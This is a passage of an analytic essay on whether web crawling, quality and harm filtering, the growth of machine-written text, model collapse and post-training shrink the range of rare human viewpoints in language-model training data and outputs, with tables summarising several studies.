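*AboutMe* is the largest audit of this kind and comes closer than most to measuring what happens to authors. Lucy and colleagues searched 24 Common Crawl snapshots from 2020 to 2023 for websites with an "about" page, where the site's creators describe themselves. They found 10.3 million such sites and paired each "about" page with a random page from the same site. Software sorted the sites into 50 topics and separated individuals from organisations. It also extracted the roles people claimed, such as "teacher" or "quilter", and the country they seemed to write from. About a quarter of the sites belonged to individuals.

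The researchers then applied ten filters from earlier models to the random pages. Five scored how closely a page resembled a reference text, one applied fixed rules, and four checked whether the page was in English. For most of the filters, they simulated a mild cut that removed the lowest-scoring 10% of pages and a harsh one that kept only the highest-scoring 10%. A filter whose scores didn't differ between groups would remove 10% of every group in the mild cut and keep 10% of every group in the harsh one.

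| Reference text | Topic most often removed (mild cut) | Role most often removed (mild cut) | Topic most often kept (harsh cut) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, books and Reddit links | Homes, 21% | Home inspector, 33% | News, 27% |
| Reddit links | Real estate, 20% | Home inspector, 31% | News, 32% |
| Pages that Wikipedia cites | Blogs, 21% | Quilter, 25% | News, 28% |
| Wikipedia (classifier) | Cleaning services, 22% | Wedding planner, 21% | Research and universities, 26% |
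| Wikipedia (how predictable the words are) | Women's fashion, 24% | Jewellery designer, 17% | Law, 24% |

The filters partly select pages by topic. At the strict cutoff, a filter trained on pages shared on Reddit kept 43% of game developers' pages, more than four times the average. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored slightly lower on all five quality measures.

The filter with fixed rules comes from Gopher, a 2021 model from DeepMind. It checks things like length, repetition and whether a page contains common words such as "the" and "of". It removed 47% of pages on women's fashion and 19% of pages on law. Many of the pages that scored badly were product lists or had originally been mostly pictures.

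For somebody like the pilot, the results are mixed. All ten filters removed organisations' pages more often than individuals', partly because so many organisations are online shops. Gopher's rules removed 28.3% of organisations' pages and 25.9% of individuals'. They also removed relatively few blogs, but three of the classifiers removed blogs more often than average. In the harsh cut, the GPT-3-style filter kept 34% of pages by people who called themselves essayists. Some groups of people who described themselves by their outlook also fared well. Gopher's rules removed only 16% of atheists' pages, and one of the English detectors was more likely to keep pages by Christians, Catholics and missionaries.

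Many topics affected a page's score more than its region did, especially with the quality filters, but the English detectors also scored pages differently by region. One detector was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. Sometimes it misclassified foreign names as foreign text, and sometimes the page did contain two languages. Pages from Asia still scored lowest on all four detectors after the researchers adjusted for topic and length. They found no significant link between a country's scores and its GDP.

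These figures describe who wrote a page and what it was about, but not how unusual its views were, so an essayist who agrees with everyone counts the same as one who wants to abolish endowments. The study also tested each filter separately, whereas people building real corpora apply several in a row.

### What do harm filters remove?

Other filters try to remove abusive or sexual text. For *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) ran seven filters on five samples of a 2024 snapshot and counted mentions of people with an entry in Wikidata, the database behind Wikipedia. They grouped these people by gender and as either Western or "post-colonial", which covers people from formerly colonised countries and some minorities in the West. The table gives the percentage of mentions that five of the filters removed.

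| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| Hate-speech classifier (fastText) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Perspective, a toxicity classifier | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Resemblance to Wikipedia | 15.1 | 17.2 | 12.7 | 11.2 |
| Resemblance to Reddit links | 44.6 | 42.6 | 33.1 | 33.4 |

The first three are harm filters, and they removed mentions of women more often than mentions of men, though the difference was trivial for Perspective. The filters are meant to remove some of this text. Among Western women, for example, the occupation they removed most often was pornographic actor. The last two are quality filters, which removed far more text and affected men more.

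Both quality filters increased the share of abusive text. The Reddit-based filter kept 55% of all sentences but 69.3% of those that the harm filters had flagged, so the share of flagged sentences rose by about a quarter.

Stranisci and Hardmeier counted the people mentioned in the text, not the people who wrote it. A hostile article about a woman and her own reply to it both count as mentions of her. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether women's writing disappears, and none about authors too obscure for Wikidata.

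### Is the filtering worth it?

One reason to filter web data is that the raw text can be heavily polluted. *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* examined the Chinese part of a 2026 Common Crawl snapshot and classified 79.5% of tokens with at least three Chinese characters as pollution, mostly from pornography. The figure was under 1% in the five cleanest of 11 open Chinese corpora. Excluding shorter tokens may exaggerate the problem because spam repeats stock phrases, but a model trained on the raw text would still learn from a large amount of pornography.

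Filtering can therefore help rare voices. Suppose 80% of a crawl is spam. If a filter removes all the spam and, by mistake, half of the pilot's essays, his share of the remaining text is still about 2.5 times what it was. But if it removes all forty essays, his share falls to zero. So a filter can raise the average share of genuine writers and still reduce how many of them remain.

Filtering also improves test scores, up to a point. When Li, Gardner and colleagues loosened a filter to keep the top 18% of one extractor's text instead of the top 11%, the score on exam questions fell from 52.9 to 47.4, but the score on the broader set of tasks barely changed. This is good evidence that strict filtering helps a model pass exams, but none of these benchmarks would show the loss of an unusual moral outlook. Lucy and colleagues also cite a 2021 study by Gao, which found that discarding too much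 text with one quality filter made models worse at some tasks.

Many quality filters are now stricter than those in *AboutMe*, and developers have changed what they mean by quality. DCLM-Baseline keeps roughly the top 11% of pages by its classifier's score. For FineWeb-Edu, a language model graded about half a million samples for educational value, and a smaller model was trained to reproduce those grades. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti estimate that only about 10% of recent FineWeb text scores high enough to be kept. The harsh cut in *AboutMe* is therefore closer to current practice than the mild one, though Lucy and colleagues didn't test either of these classifiers. An educational filter might well keep an article explaining how perpetual trusts work but reject an essay arguing that nobody should set one up.

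Researchers have tested few remedies and judged them mainly by benchmark scores. Combining extractors recovers a lot of text with little loss in those scores, and it worked better than loosening the filter. Nobody has checked whether the recovered pages contain more varied opinions. The developers of Olmo 3 rank pages within each topic, which should stop a classifier from favouring news over quilting, though it could still favour one kind of writer within each topic.

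Another option, which GPT-3's developers used, is to sample pages according to their scores instead of applying a fixed cut-off. If all forty of the pilot's essays score badly, a fixed cut-off removes every one. If each instead has an independent 10% chance of staying, there is a 98.5% chance that at least one survives. That would preserve his viewpoint but also let in some junk.

Other proposals remain untested. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti suggest giving more weight to the kinds of sites that opt out most, to restore the balance a corpus would have had without opt-outs. Baack suggests that Common Crawl could ask people from poorly covered communities which sites it should visit.

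### How large is each loss?

The studies measure different things, so nobody can multiply their figures to get a total.

| Stage | Loss | Measured in |
|---|---|---|
| Crawling | 74% of responding Slovak domains missing from three months of crawls | Domains |
| Opt-outs | about 2% of the same domains block CCBot | Domains |
| Opt-outs | 8% of FineWeb-Edu, if developers honour them | Tokens |
| Extraction | 32% to 56% of what three extractors find together, depending on which one a developer uses | Tokens |
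| Quality filter | about 89% of pages in DCLM-Baseline's final selection | Pages |
| Harm filters | 0.1% to 4% | Mentions of people |

The crawler's choices and the quality filter appear to remove far more than opt-outs do, although opt-outs get most of the publicity. Crawling puts small, poorly linked sites at a disadvantage, and filtering keeps or removes them depending on how a classifier scores them, while opt-outs mostly remove their larger competitors.

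Some of these losses are easier to reverse than others. A developer who regrets a filter or an extractor can run a different one on the same snapshot. A later crawl can still fetch a page that earlier crawls missed, but only if its author keeps paying for the domain.

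## Is machine-written text crowding out rare human writing?

An essay that gets past every crawler and filter can still become a smaller share of the corpus as the rest of the web grows. Since late 2022, language models have produced much of that growth. This could harm rare voices through dilution, in which people keep writing but their text makes up less of the total, or through replacement, in which people stop writing or let a model write for them. Both would narrow the corpus, the second claim in the chain, but replacement is harder to undo. If the ferry pilot's essays are only diluted, a developer can restore their share by removing machine-written pages, but no one can recover essays the pilot never wrote.

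### How much of the web is machine-written?

The broadest estimate comes from Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They sampled 5.1 million pages with at least 500 characters of main text, in all languages, from 71 Common Crawl snapshots between January 2019 and August 2026. They estimate that a model had written or edited text on 24% of such pages in August 2026. The share was close to zero before 2022, and since January 2025 it has grown by about eight percentage points a year.

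Detectors make mistakes in both directions, so the share of pages they flag can be misleading. The researchers assumed that people wrote almost everything on the web before 2022 and treated flags on those pages as false alarms. Their main detector, an open model from the company Pangram, wrongly flagged 4.5% of English pages from that period. In benchmark tests, it caught about 72.5% of English text that a model had written entirely. If a detector with these error rates flags 20% of pages, the true share is:

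(0.20 − 0.045) / (0.725 − 0.045) ≈ 23%

The subtraction in the numerator removes false alarms, and the division corrects for the pages the detector missed. Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate version in which the error rates vary with factors such as language.

The trend in machine-written text is more certain than its current share. The researchers assumed that the detectors' accuracy changed only once, after 2021. In a small trial, they let the false-alarm rate drift gradually, which fitted the data about equally well but put the latest share between 9% and 22%. They also ran a second detector on English pages, but it did little better than chance, so the estimate depends mostly on Pangram's detector.

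Two other studies give figures that seem hard to reconcile with 24%. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, found signs of AI authorship on 10% of English pages in July 2026, but on 35% of those published after ChatGPT's release. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, found that a model had written or helped to write about 35% of new websites by mid-2025.

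| | Visokay and colleagues | Bestvater and colleagues | Dolezal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Common Crawl | Common Crawl | Wayback Machine |
| Pages | Any language, any age | English, any age | English, newly archived, one per host |
| Text tested | Main text of at least 500 characters | All the text on the page | Longest paragraph, if at least 100 words |
| Corrected for detector errors? | Yes | No | No |
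| Result | 24% (33% for English-only pages) | 10% (35% for newer pages with a date) | 35% |

For English pages, the gap between the two Common Crawl studies is even wider, at 33% against 10%. Much of the gap comes from which pages each study counts. Visokay and colleagues exclude pages with too little main text, which on average make up 42% of Common Crawl's captures. If people wrote all the excluded pages, the 33% would fall to about 19% of all English pages. Bestvater and colleagues also did not adjust for machine-written pages that their detector missed.

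Visokay and colleagues calculate that their detector would flag 13% to 19% of all English captures if they skipped extracting the main text. The 10% figure lies below this range, although they describe the range as bracketing it, so part of the gap remains unexplained. The two teams may have used different cut-off scores for the same detector.

The detector flags 10% of all pages in a snapshot but 35% of those published since ChatGPT's release, because most pages are older. If it flags 1% of the older pages, these rates are consistent with about a quarter of the pages being new. But Pew Research Center, which published the study, could find a publication date on only 10% to 15% of pages, and it warns that these aren't a random subset. Many are probably news articles and blog posts, and people may use models more for those than for other pages.

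The match with the 35% that Dolezal and colleagues found is partly luck, since their data end a year earlier and they used a different detector. Their "new websites" are really pages that the Wayback Machine had archived for the first time that month, which could include new pages on old sites. Even so, both studies suggest that machine-written text makes up a far larger share of new pages than of the web as a whole.

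### Which sites does it come from?

Visokay and colleagues sorted domains into six tiers by PageRank. In the top tier, which holds a few hundred domains such as Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, 11.6% of pages contained machine-written or machine-edited text. In the bottom tier, the share was 27.5%. That tier holds 90% of domains, including small businesses, local clubs and personal sites, and probably the pilot's site too. The order of the tiers by share of machine text hardly changed when the researchers adjusted for language, page length and type of domain.

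The two lowest tiers account for 79% of the growth in machine-written text, not much more than their 71% share of the pages.

These tiers don't distinguish a retired pilot's essays from a roofing contractor's advice page. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) comes closer by looking for sites where a model wrote most of the prose, judging each site by 15 pages. Such sites made up 20.9% of those whose earliest sampled page dated from the first seven months of 2026. About 80% of the machine-written sites had a clear financial motive, such as selling a service or showing advertisements, compared with 60% of other sites. Few were personal sites or belonged to organisations. Much of the machine-written text on poorly linked sites therefore probably comes from commercial sites in the pilot's tier, not from people like him.

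He and Govindan treat their figures as lower bounds because their detector misses text from the newest models. It recognised none of the test sites they made with GPT-6.1 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5 as machine-written. Pangram's commercial detector identified all the newly generated pages they gave it, but using it on the whole sample would have cost over 300 times as much.

A quality filter won't necessarily remove machine-written text. He and Govindan counted only pages that had passed the filter from Dolma, an open training corpus, so a lot of this text can evidently get through at least one filter that developers use.

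### How large is the dilution?

If machine-written pages are added to the web without replacing human ones until they make up 24% of it, every human page's share falls by 24%. The pilot's one token in 150 million would become about one in 200 million, assuming that all the text comes from the web and the new pages are of average length. The dilution could be smaller, because the 24% includes pages that people wrote and a model only edited. It could be larger, because long pages are twice as likely as short ones to contain machine-written text.

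This effect is small compared with that of a quality filter, which can multiply a page's share several times or reduce it to zero, but it is growing. At the recent pace, half of all eligible pages would contain machine-written or machine-edited text by about the end of 2029.

Machine-written pages can also push human-written ones out of a snapshot altogether. Common Crawl's monthly quota favours new pages, so a site that publishes thousands of machine-written articles may take places that would have gone to older human-written pages.

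### Has the web become less varied?

Dolezal and colleagues tested whether the range of ideas on the web shrinks as machine-written text spreads. They took 33 monthly samples of web pages, from August 2022 to May 2025, converted each page's text into an embedding of 384 numbers, and calculated the average similarity between pairs of pages. Pairs of machine-written pages had an average similarity of 0.0701, compared with 0.0526 for pairs of other pages. Average similarity also tended to be higher in months when machine-written text was more common. The correlation was 0.47, and one that strong would arise by chance 0.4% of the time if the two were unrelated.

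The gap between 0.0701 and 0.0526 is easier to judge as an effective number of pages. Leinster and Cobbold's measure at order 2, the reciprocal of each figure, is about 14 for the machine-written pages and 19 for the others, a difference of a quarter. (This is only approximate, since similarities between embeddings can be negative, which their measure doesn't allow.)

Mixing the two kinds of page makes the difference much smaller. Suppose 35% of pages are machine-written, and a machine-written page is as similar to a human page as two human pages are to each other. Average similarity is then 0.0547, only 4% higher than for human pages alone. If the machine-written pages covered subjects that people had neglected, the mixture could be more varied than the human pages.

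The monthly correlation is weaker evidence than its probability suggests, because both series may simply have been rising over the same period. The share of machine-written text grew through nearly the whole study, so it would correlate with almost anything else that grew, including a gradual change in which pages the Wayback Machine collects. The 0.4% also assumes that each month is independent of the one before. (Dolezal and colleagues tested six hypotheses, which makes a fluke more likely, but this result would survive a standard correction for that.)

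A better test would compare month-to-month changes, which removes a shared trend. Another would remove the machine-written pages from every sample and measure how similar the remaining pages are. If their similarity also rose, something other than machine-written text would have to be making pages more alike, unless people had begun to imitate that text.

The direct comparison of 0.0701 with 0.0526 is independent of the trend but depends on who uses the models. If plumbers use them more than essayists do, machine-written pages will resemble one another because they are about plumbing. A fair comparison would match pages by topic and format.

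Embeddings mostly reflect subject matter, so paragraphs with similar embeddings don't necessarily express similar viewpoints. The researchers suggest that the range of acceptable opinion online may be narrowing, but their test doesn't measure opinion.

They found no significant loss of variety in style. The correlation was 0.24, with a 17% probability of arising by chance. This result is weak evidence against a loss, because with only 33 months of data the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.5. The measure is also crude, because it compares which three-character sequences appear on two pages and so mostly picks up common words and shared vocabulary. Bestvater and colleagues instead counted particular writing habits and found clear changes. On pages published since ChatGPT's release, em dashes were about twice as frequent in 2026 as in 2023, and the "it's not just X, it's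 Y" construction was nearly three times as frequent.

### What happens when models train on other models' text?

Today's machine-written pages will end up in the training data of later models. If each model reproduces rare text a little less reliably than common text, the losses could build up.

Some rare views disappear even if the models are perfect. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 essays, of which 900 express one common view and the other 100 each express a different rare view. A model learns these proportions exactly and writes 1,000 new essays at random, which become the entire corpus for the next model. Each rare view has a 0.1% chance of appearing in any one essay, so the chance that it appears in none is 0.999 to the thousandth power, or about 37%. About 63 rare views survive the first round. On average, rare views still make up 10% of the essays, because some survivors now appear two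 or three times. But a view that has disappeared can't come back, and after ten rounds only about 16 remain.

Models may also overproduce common views. Suppose instead that each model produces rare views at half the rate found in its training text. The table compares a corpus containing only the latest model's 1,000 essays with one that keeps all earlier text and adds 1,000 essays each round.

| Round | Share of rare views if new text replaces old | Share of rare views if old text stays |
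|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 5% | 7.5% |
| 2 | 2.5% | 6.3% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 4.5% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 3.4% |

Keeping old text in the corpus prevents a view from being lost completely, because all 100 original essays are still there after ten rounds. But those essays and their imitations make up a shrinking share of the corpus.

Shumailov and colleagues brought this problem to wide attention in a 2024 *Nature* paper, calling it model collapse and describing two stages. The model first loses information about rare cases, the tails of the distribution, and later produces text that bears little resemblance to the original. In one experiment, they trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, then a series of models, each on text generated by the one before. The later models' perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts real text, rose and then settled 12.5% to 50% above the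 first model's.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse, only one of which is the disappearance of rare data. They argue that the Wikipedia experiment didn't show collapse by that definition. This seems to slightly understate the evidence, because the later models increasingly produced text to which the first model would have assigned a high probability, as one would expect if rare text were disappearing. But the experiment didn't track any particular rare content.

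Their main objection is that many of the alarming results come from experiments that delete all earlier data after every round, which developers don't do. Gerstgrasser and colleagues made the same point in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024). In their experiments, collapse no longer occurred when synthetic text accumulated alongside the original data. According to *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026), researchers have proved that variety inevitably collapses if each generation's output completely replaces the training data, whereas accumulation can keep it stable.

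These replies make a general breakdown of future models look unlikely, but are less reassuring about rare voices. A model can get worse at something that makes up a millionth of its training text while its average performance holds steady. Schaeffer and colleagues themselves regard the loss of rare data as a real threat that deserves more attention. According to *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), it is still an open question when this loss occurs in large-scale training.

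Accumulation also protects only writing that somebody has already collected. Essays that the pilot published in 2014 may be safe in old Common Crawl snapshots, where new machine-written text can't displace them, but somebody who starts writing in 2026 will appear only in snapshots where about a quarter of the substantial pages contain machine-written or machine-edited text.

### Do several different models preserve more?

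The web mixes the output of many models, so a model rarely trains only on text from its own predecessors. Hodel and West tested whether this mixing helps. They divided a fixed amount of Wikipedia text among one, two, four or sixteen small models. In each round, the models generated new text, which the researchers pooled, shuffled and divided among the models again for training.

The single model did best at first because it was trained on all the original text, which the groups split among their models. But it deteriorated quickly, and over ten rounds the group of four had the lowest average perplexity. The group of sixteen started badly and then improved. With larger models, the group of sixteen did best over ten rounds. Replacing 10% of the generated text with real text in every round helped the single model most, but larger groups still did better over many rounds.

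Part of this advantage may come from each model training on less text. Once the generated text is poor, training on less of it does less harm. Hodel and West acknowledge this effect, but their further tests suggest it doesn't explain the whole difference. They think the models also benefit from training on text they wouldn't have generated themselves.

The original source of machine-written text also matters. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyses networks of models mathematically and concludes that a model can train entirely on synthetic text without collapsing, as long as all its sources are stable. A model collapses if text from an unstable source reaches it, even through other models.

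Hodel and West measured how well the models predicted ordinary Wikipedia text, which is weak evidence of whether any rare viewpoint survived. A group of models could score well on that test even after losing everything like the pilot's essays. Their largest models had about 350 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of today's leading systems.

### Have people stopped writing?

The best evidence of replacement comes from websites that existed before ChatGPT. For each of 34,172 such sites, He and Govindan collected at least four pages dated before its release and at least four dated after. They scored each page by how machine-like its text was. On 4,774 of the sites, or 14.0%, at least three-quarters of the later pages looked more machine-like than three-quarters of the earlier ones. When they shuffled the dates at random, only 334 sites met this test on average, so chance explains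 little of the result.

One of these sites, about employee benefits, kept the same author's name and the same subjects, but its articles became shorter and more formulaic. A reader might not notice the change. Some of the 14% may have shifted because a new human author with a more predictable style took over. Because machine-written text rarely dominates personal sites, most of the people it replaced were probably writing for businesses.

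Machine-written text can also fill abandoned domains. He and Govindan examined 1,669 machine-dominated sites that appeared in Bing searches and had archived pages from before 2023. A third seem to use domains that had been dormant or barely used. CGS.org, for example, once belonged to the Center for Governmental Studies, a nonprofit, and later hosted generic blog posts on subjects from weather to tattoos. If the pilot let his domain lapse, somebody could fill it with machine-written boating advice, and a count of active domains would show no loss. In such cases, though, the human author had usually left the site before the machine-written text appeared.

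The evidence from platforms is mixed. In 2024, del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs reported that language models had reduced public knowledge sharing on question-and-answer sites, a finding cited in *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange* (2026). *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (2025) reports that Wikipedia articles resembling ChatGPT's output lost views relative to other articles after ChatGPT's release. It also reports inconclusive signs that those articles received fewer edits.

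Reddit seems to have held up better. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) found no fall in requests for information. It also found, in 223,775 comments from 149 communities, no greater rise in machine-written replies in information-seeking communities than in others. Reddit's traffic also held up among people who adopted chatbots, which is consistent with these findings. People who want a factual answer may switch to a chatbot more readily than people who want to argue about a subject with someone who cares about it.

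People can also keep posting while a model supplies the words. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) compared political comments from before and after ChatGPT's release. People who seldom posted began to write longer comments that looked considerably more machine-written, while regular posters changed much less. A count of authors would not show this change. The writer's opinion survives if a model only tidies the grammar, but if it also supplies the argument, an occasional writer with an odd view may end up posting a more ordinary one.

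Sites that still rely on people may be publishing less. He and Govindan looked at sites for which the Wayback Machine had found at least five new pages every year from 2020 to 2022. After ChatGPT's release, the machine-dominated sites gained new archived pages at a median of 2.3 times their earlier rate, while the other 1,389 sites gained them at 0.7 times their earlier rate. The drop could mean that human authors are giving up, perhaps because they have lost readers to chatbots. It could also come from how the sites were chosen, since any group of sites selected for being active in certain years tends to slow down afterwards as some owners lose interest. Repeating the calculation for sites that were active from 2015 to 2017 would show how much they had slowed by 2020, before ChatGPT existed.

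## Do models trained on narrower text express a narrower range of values?

Even if a filter discards the ferry pilot's essays, or they become a smaller share of the web, chatbot users would lose something only if the base model learned less about outlooks like his, the difference survived post-training, and it showed in the answers they read. A model may be able to argue that nobody should build a dam that will outlive them, yet never do so unless a user asks. Each step needs separate evidence, because a chatbot that expresses few opinions could have lost the others at any step.

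### From the corpus to the base model

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) compared the political opinions in training text with those of the resulting models. They chose three open models whose training data don't overlap (Olmo 3, Falcon2 and Pythia) and sampled between 175,000 and 474,000 English documents from each pretraining dataset. They used language models to classify the documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral (centrist or apolitical). About 5% of the documents leaned left or right, with 1.7 to 2.6 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. The true ratio may be higher, because the classifier identified 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones in a set of news articles that people had labelled.

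Another language model judged whether documents supported or opposed each of eight policies, such as a larger welfare state or stricter immigration rules. A dataset's stance on a policy is the number of supporting documents minus the number of opposing ones, divided by their total, so 70 in favour and 30 against gives 0.4. To score the models on the same scale, the researchers took 239 statements from websites that help Europeans choose a party. They put each statement to each model 2,160 times, in different wordings and formats.

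The table shows how closely each model's stances on the eight policies followed those in its training data.

| Model | Training data | Correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, base | Main pretraining corpus | 0.92 | 0.62 to 0.99 |
| Olmo 3, base | More heavily filtered text from late in pretraining | 0.91 | 0.59 to 0.98 |
| Falcon2 | RefinedWeb | 0.88 | 0.46 to 0.98 |
| Pythia | The Pile | 0.66 | −0.09 to 0.93 |
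| Olmo 3 after training on sample answers | The sample answers | 0.96 | 0.80 to 0.99 |
| Olmo 3 after preference training (two versions) | The preference data | 0.93 for each | 0.67 to 0.99 |

The average across the seven pairs is 0.88. The intervals are wide because each correlation uses only eight policies, and Pythia's result is weak partly because many of its answers were invalid.

A more serious problem is that the four pretraining datasets express nearly the same stances, with an average correlation of 0.96. If a model correlates at 0.88 with its own dataset, and that dataset correlates at 0.96 with another, the model must correlate at between 0.71 and 0.98 with the other dataset, even without training on it. A base model's only source of opinions is its training text, so the text must shape its stances somehow. But these datasets are too alike to show how much a model's stances would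 change if its text did. Ceron and colleagues describe the link as an association, not as proof of cause.

Correlation also can't detect a narrowing. It ignores scale, so a model that doubled the strength of every stance in its corpus would still score 1. An average stance doesn't measure how many different positions went into it. If 70 pages in a corpus favour dams and 30 oppose them, the average is 0.4 whether the 30 opposing pages all make the same argument or each make a different one.

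The datasets' developers filtered them differently, yet the stances on all eight policies point in the same direction and differ mainly in strength, chiefly on foreign and economic policy. Ceron and colleagues conclude that curation has a limited effect on a corpus's broad political orientation. This is some evidence that filters don't remove one side of politics wholesale, but the loss of views as scarce as the pilot's wouldn't show up in eight policy averages.

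### Changing the text and testing the model

To show that the corpus affects the values a model expresses, researchers have to change the corpus and retrain. Ceron and colleagues report that several earlier attempts to give models particular political opinions, including one by Feng and colleagues in 2023, shifted a model's leaning slightly. Fan and colleagues did alter a whole pretraining corpus, by removing sites that had opted out of AI crawling, but they tested the resulting models on knowledge and reasoning rather than values.

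The same design would work for values. Researchers could pick a few hundred writers with unusual outlooks, remove all their pages from one copy of a corpus, and replace them with ordinary pages of the same length and topic. They would then train several small models on each copy, since models trained on identical text differ a little by chance. They would measure how well each model predicts essays by those writers that are in neither copy, how often it takes the writers' positions without being asked to, and whether it can argue for those positions on request.

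It would also help to know how often a view must appear before a model learns it, and whether learning depends on the view's count or its share of the training data. A filter that deletes the pilot's essays lowers both, but machine-written pages that dilute them lower only their share, so dilution would do no harm if only the count mattered.

There is reason to expect that count affects what a model can say and share affects what it says unprompted. To continue an essay in the pilot's manner, a model needs enough examples to learn how the argument goes. But a model trained to predict text also learns how common each continuation is. If one in a thousand essays about dams argues for his view, a model that predicted perfectly would produce that argument in about one in a thousand of its own dam essays, whether the corpus held forty essays arguing for it or forty thousand.

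The pilot's share of the relevant text may also be much larger than one token in 150 million. Adding a billion pages about knitting to a billion-page corpus would halve his share of the corpus, but it wouldn't change the proportion of dam essays that agree with him. If only 4,000 pages in the corpus discussed whether a decision should outlive the people who made it, his forty pages would be 1% of them.

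Real models predict imperfectly and have limited capacity, so they may fail to retain something that appears only forty times among billions of other pages. Researchers could test this by planting essays that defend an invented conviction. They could put forty in a small corpus, forty in a corpus ten times larger, and 400 in a second copy of the larger corpus, then train a model on each. The first two corpora would contain the same number of planted essays, and the first and third would contain the same share, so comparing the three models would separate the effect of count from the effect of share. Repetition complicates the count, because a developer may train a model on the best-scoring pages seven times.

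### What post-training does to the spread of opinion

The evidence on post-training is better, because several developers have released the same model before and after it. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested three such pairs on 59 economic questions that Pew Research Center had put to Americans. In the emulation task, the model answered repeatedly in its own words as if it were a survey participant, and another model sorted the replies into Pew's four answer options. In the estimation task, the researchers asked the model directly what percentage of people would choose each option.

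The figures below are average errors. An error of 0.26 means that 26% of the answers would have to move to a different option to match the real survey.

| Model | Emulation, base | Emulation, post-trained | Estimation, base | Estimation, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.19 |

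Post-training made all three models worse at producing a realistic range of answers, though two became better at describing that range. Those two evidently still had information about how opinions vary, but their own answers no longer reflected it.

The base models' results are less impressive than a comparison with the other models suggests. Spreading answers evenly over the four options, which requires no knowledge of the public, gives an error of 0.27. The base models did clearly better than that only on a second measure, which penalises near misses less. A wide spread of answers can therefore come from noise rather than from knowledge of what people think.

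The researchers also asked the models to answer as members of six groups, such as Democrats, Protestants and people with high incomes. The base models made the differences between groups about 70% of their real size, and the post-trained models made them about twice their real size. Post-trained models also repeated themselves far more. Each group became more uniform and more unlike the others, roughly as in a stereotype. In ecological terms, alpha diversity (within groups) fell and beta diversity (between groups) rose.

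In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei (2026) tested Llama 3.1 70B at each stage of an open post-training recipe called Tulu 3. Ziaei gave the model a short description of a World Values Survey respondent and asked it to predict that person's answer to a survey question. The test used 10,000 respondent-question pairs, covering six questions and twelve countries. The last column compares the standard deviation of the predictions with that of the real answers.

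| Stage | Correct predictions | Spread relative to people |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50.3% | 1.22 |
| After training on sample answers | 51.2% | 0.59 |
| After preference training | 49.7% | 0.64 |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 50.6% | 0.60 |
| Preference-trained model, trained further on survey answers | 57.9% | 0.50 |

The first stage of post-training removed half of the spread in the model's answers, and the later stages restored almost none of it. Some of the lost spread must have been noise, since the base model's answers varied more than people's do. But the base model was still the closest to people of all the models tested, by a measure that compares whole distributions of answers.

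Accuracy is a misleading goal here. Always choosing the most popular answer to each question, regardless of the respondent, would be right 52.6% of the time but would produce no spread within a country. Training a model to predict individuals' answers correctly therefore pushes it towards the majority. In the last row of the table, accuracy improved, but the predictions kept between 70% and 87% of the real spread for rich Western countries and only 11% for Nigeria. Making the model choose its words more randomly didn't help, because even at the highest setting tried, only 3.7% of its answers changed.

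Other comparisons mostly agree. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) found that base models matched human behaviour better than their post-trained versions in almost every direct comparison. But *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) found mixed results for OLMo 2, an earlier model from the makers of Olmo 3. Post-training moved its answers closer to people's on the World Values Survey and further away on two other surveys. A model can give a narrower range of answers and still match people better if those answers are centred closer to theirs, so agreement with a survey isn't quite a measure of spread.

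### Why would post-training narrow a model?

Part of the explanation is arithmetic. In preference training, developers often use people's choices between pairs of answers to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score. They then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for diverging from the base model. Suppose the base model gives two opposed answers equally often, and 55% of raters prefer the first. Under the standard model of preferences, the first answer scores ln(55/45), or about 0.20, higher than the second.

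Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, give a formula for the odds between two answers if training succeeds completely: the odds in the base model multiplied by e^(β × the gap in scores), where β is larger when the penalty is weaker. In this example, the odds become (55/45)^β. At β = 1, the model gives the first answer 55% of the time, as the raters would. Without any change to the corpus, that share rises to 88% at β = 10 and 98% at β = 20.

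Post-training data may already lean to one side politically. In the two post-training datasets that Ceron and colleagues examined, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by 4.5 to 1 in one and 6.3 to 1 in the other, a much larger imbalance than in any of the pretraining data. Political documents were also about half as common in the post-training data as in the pretraining data.

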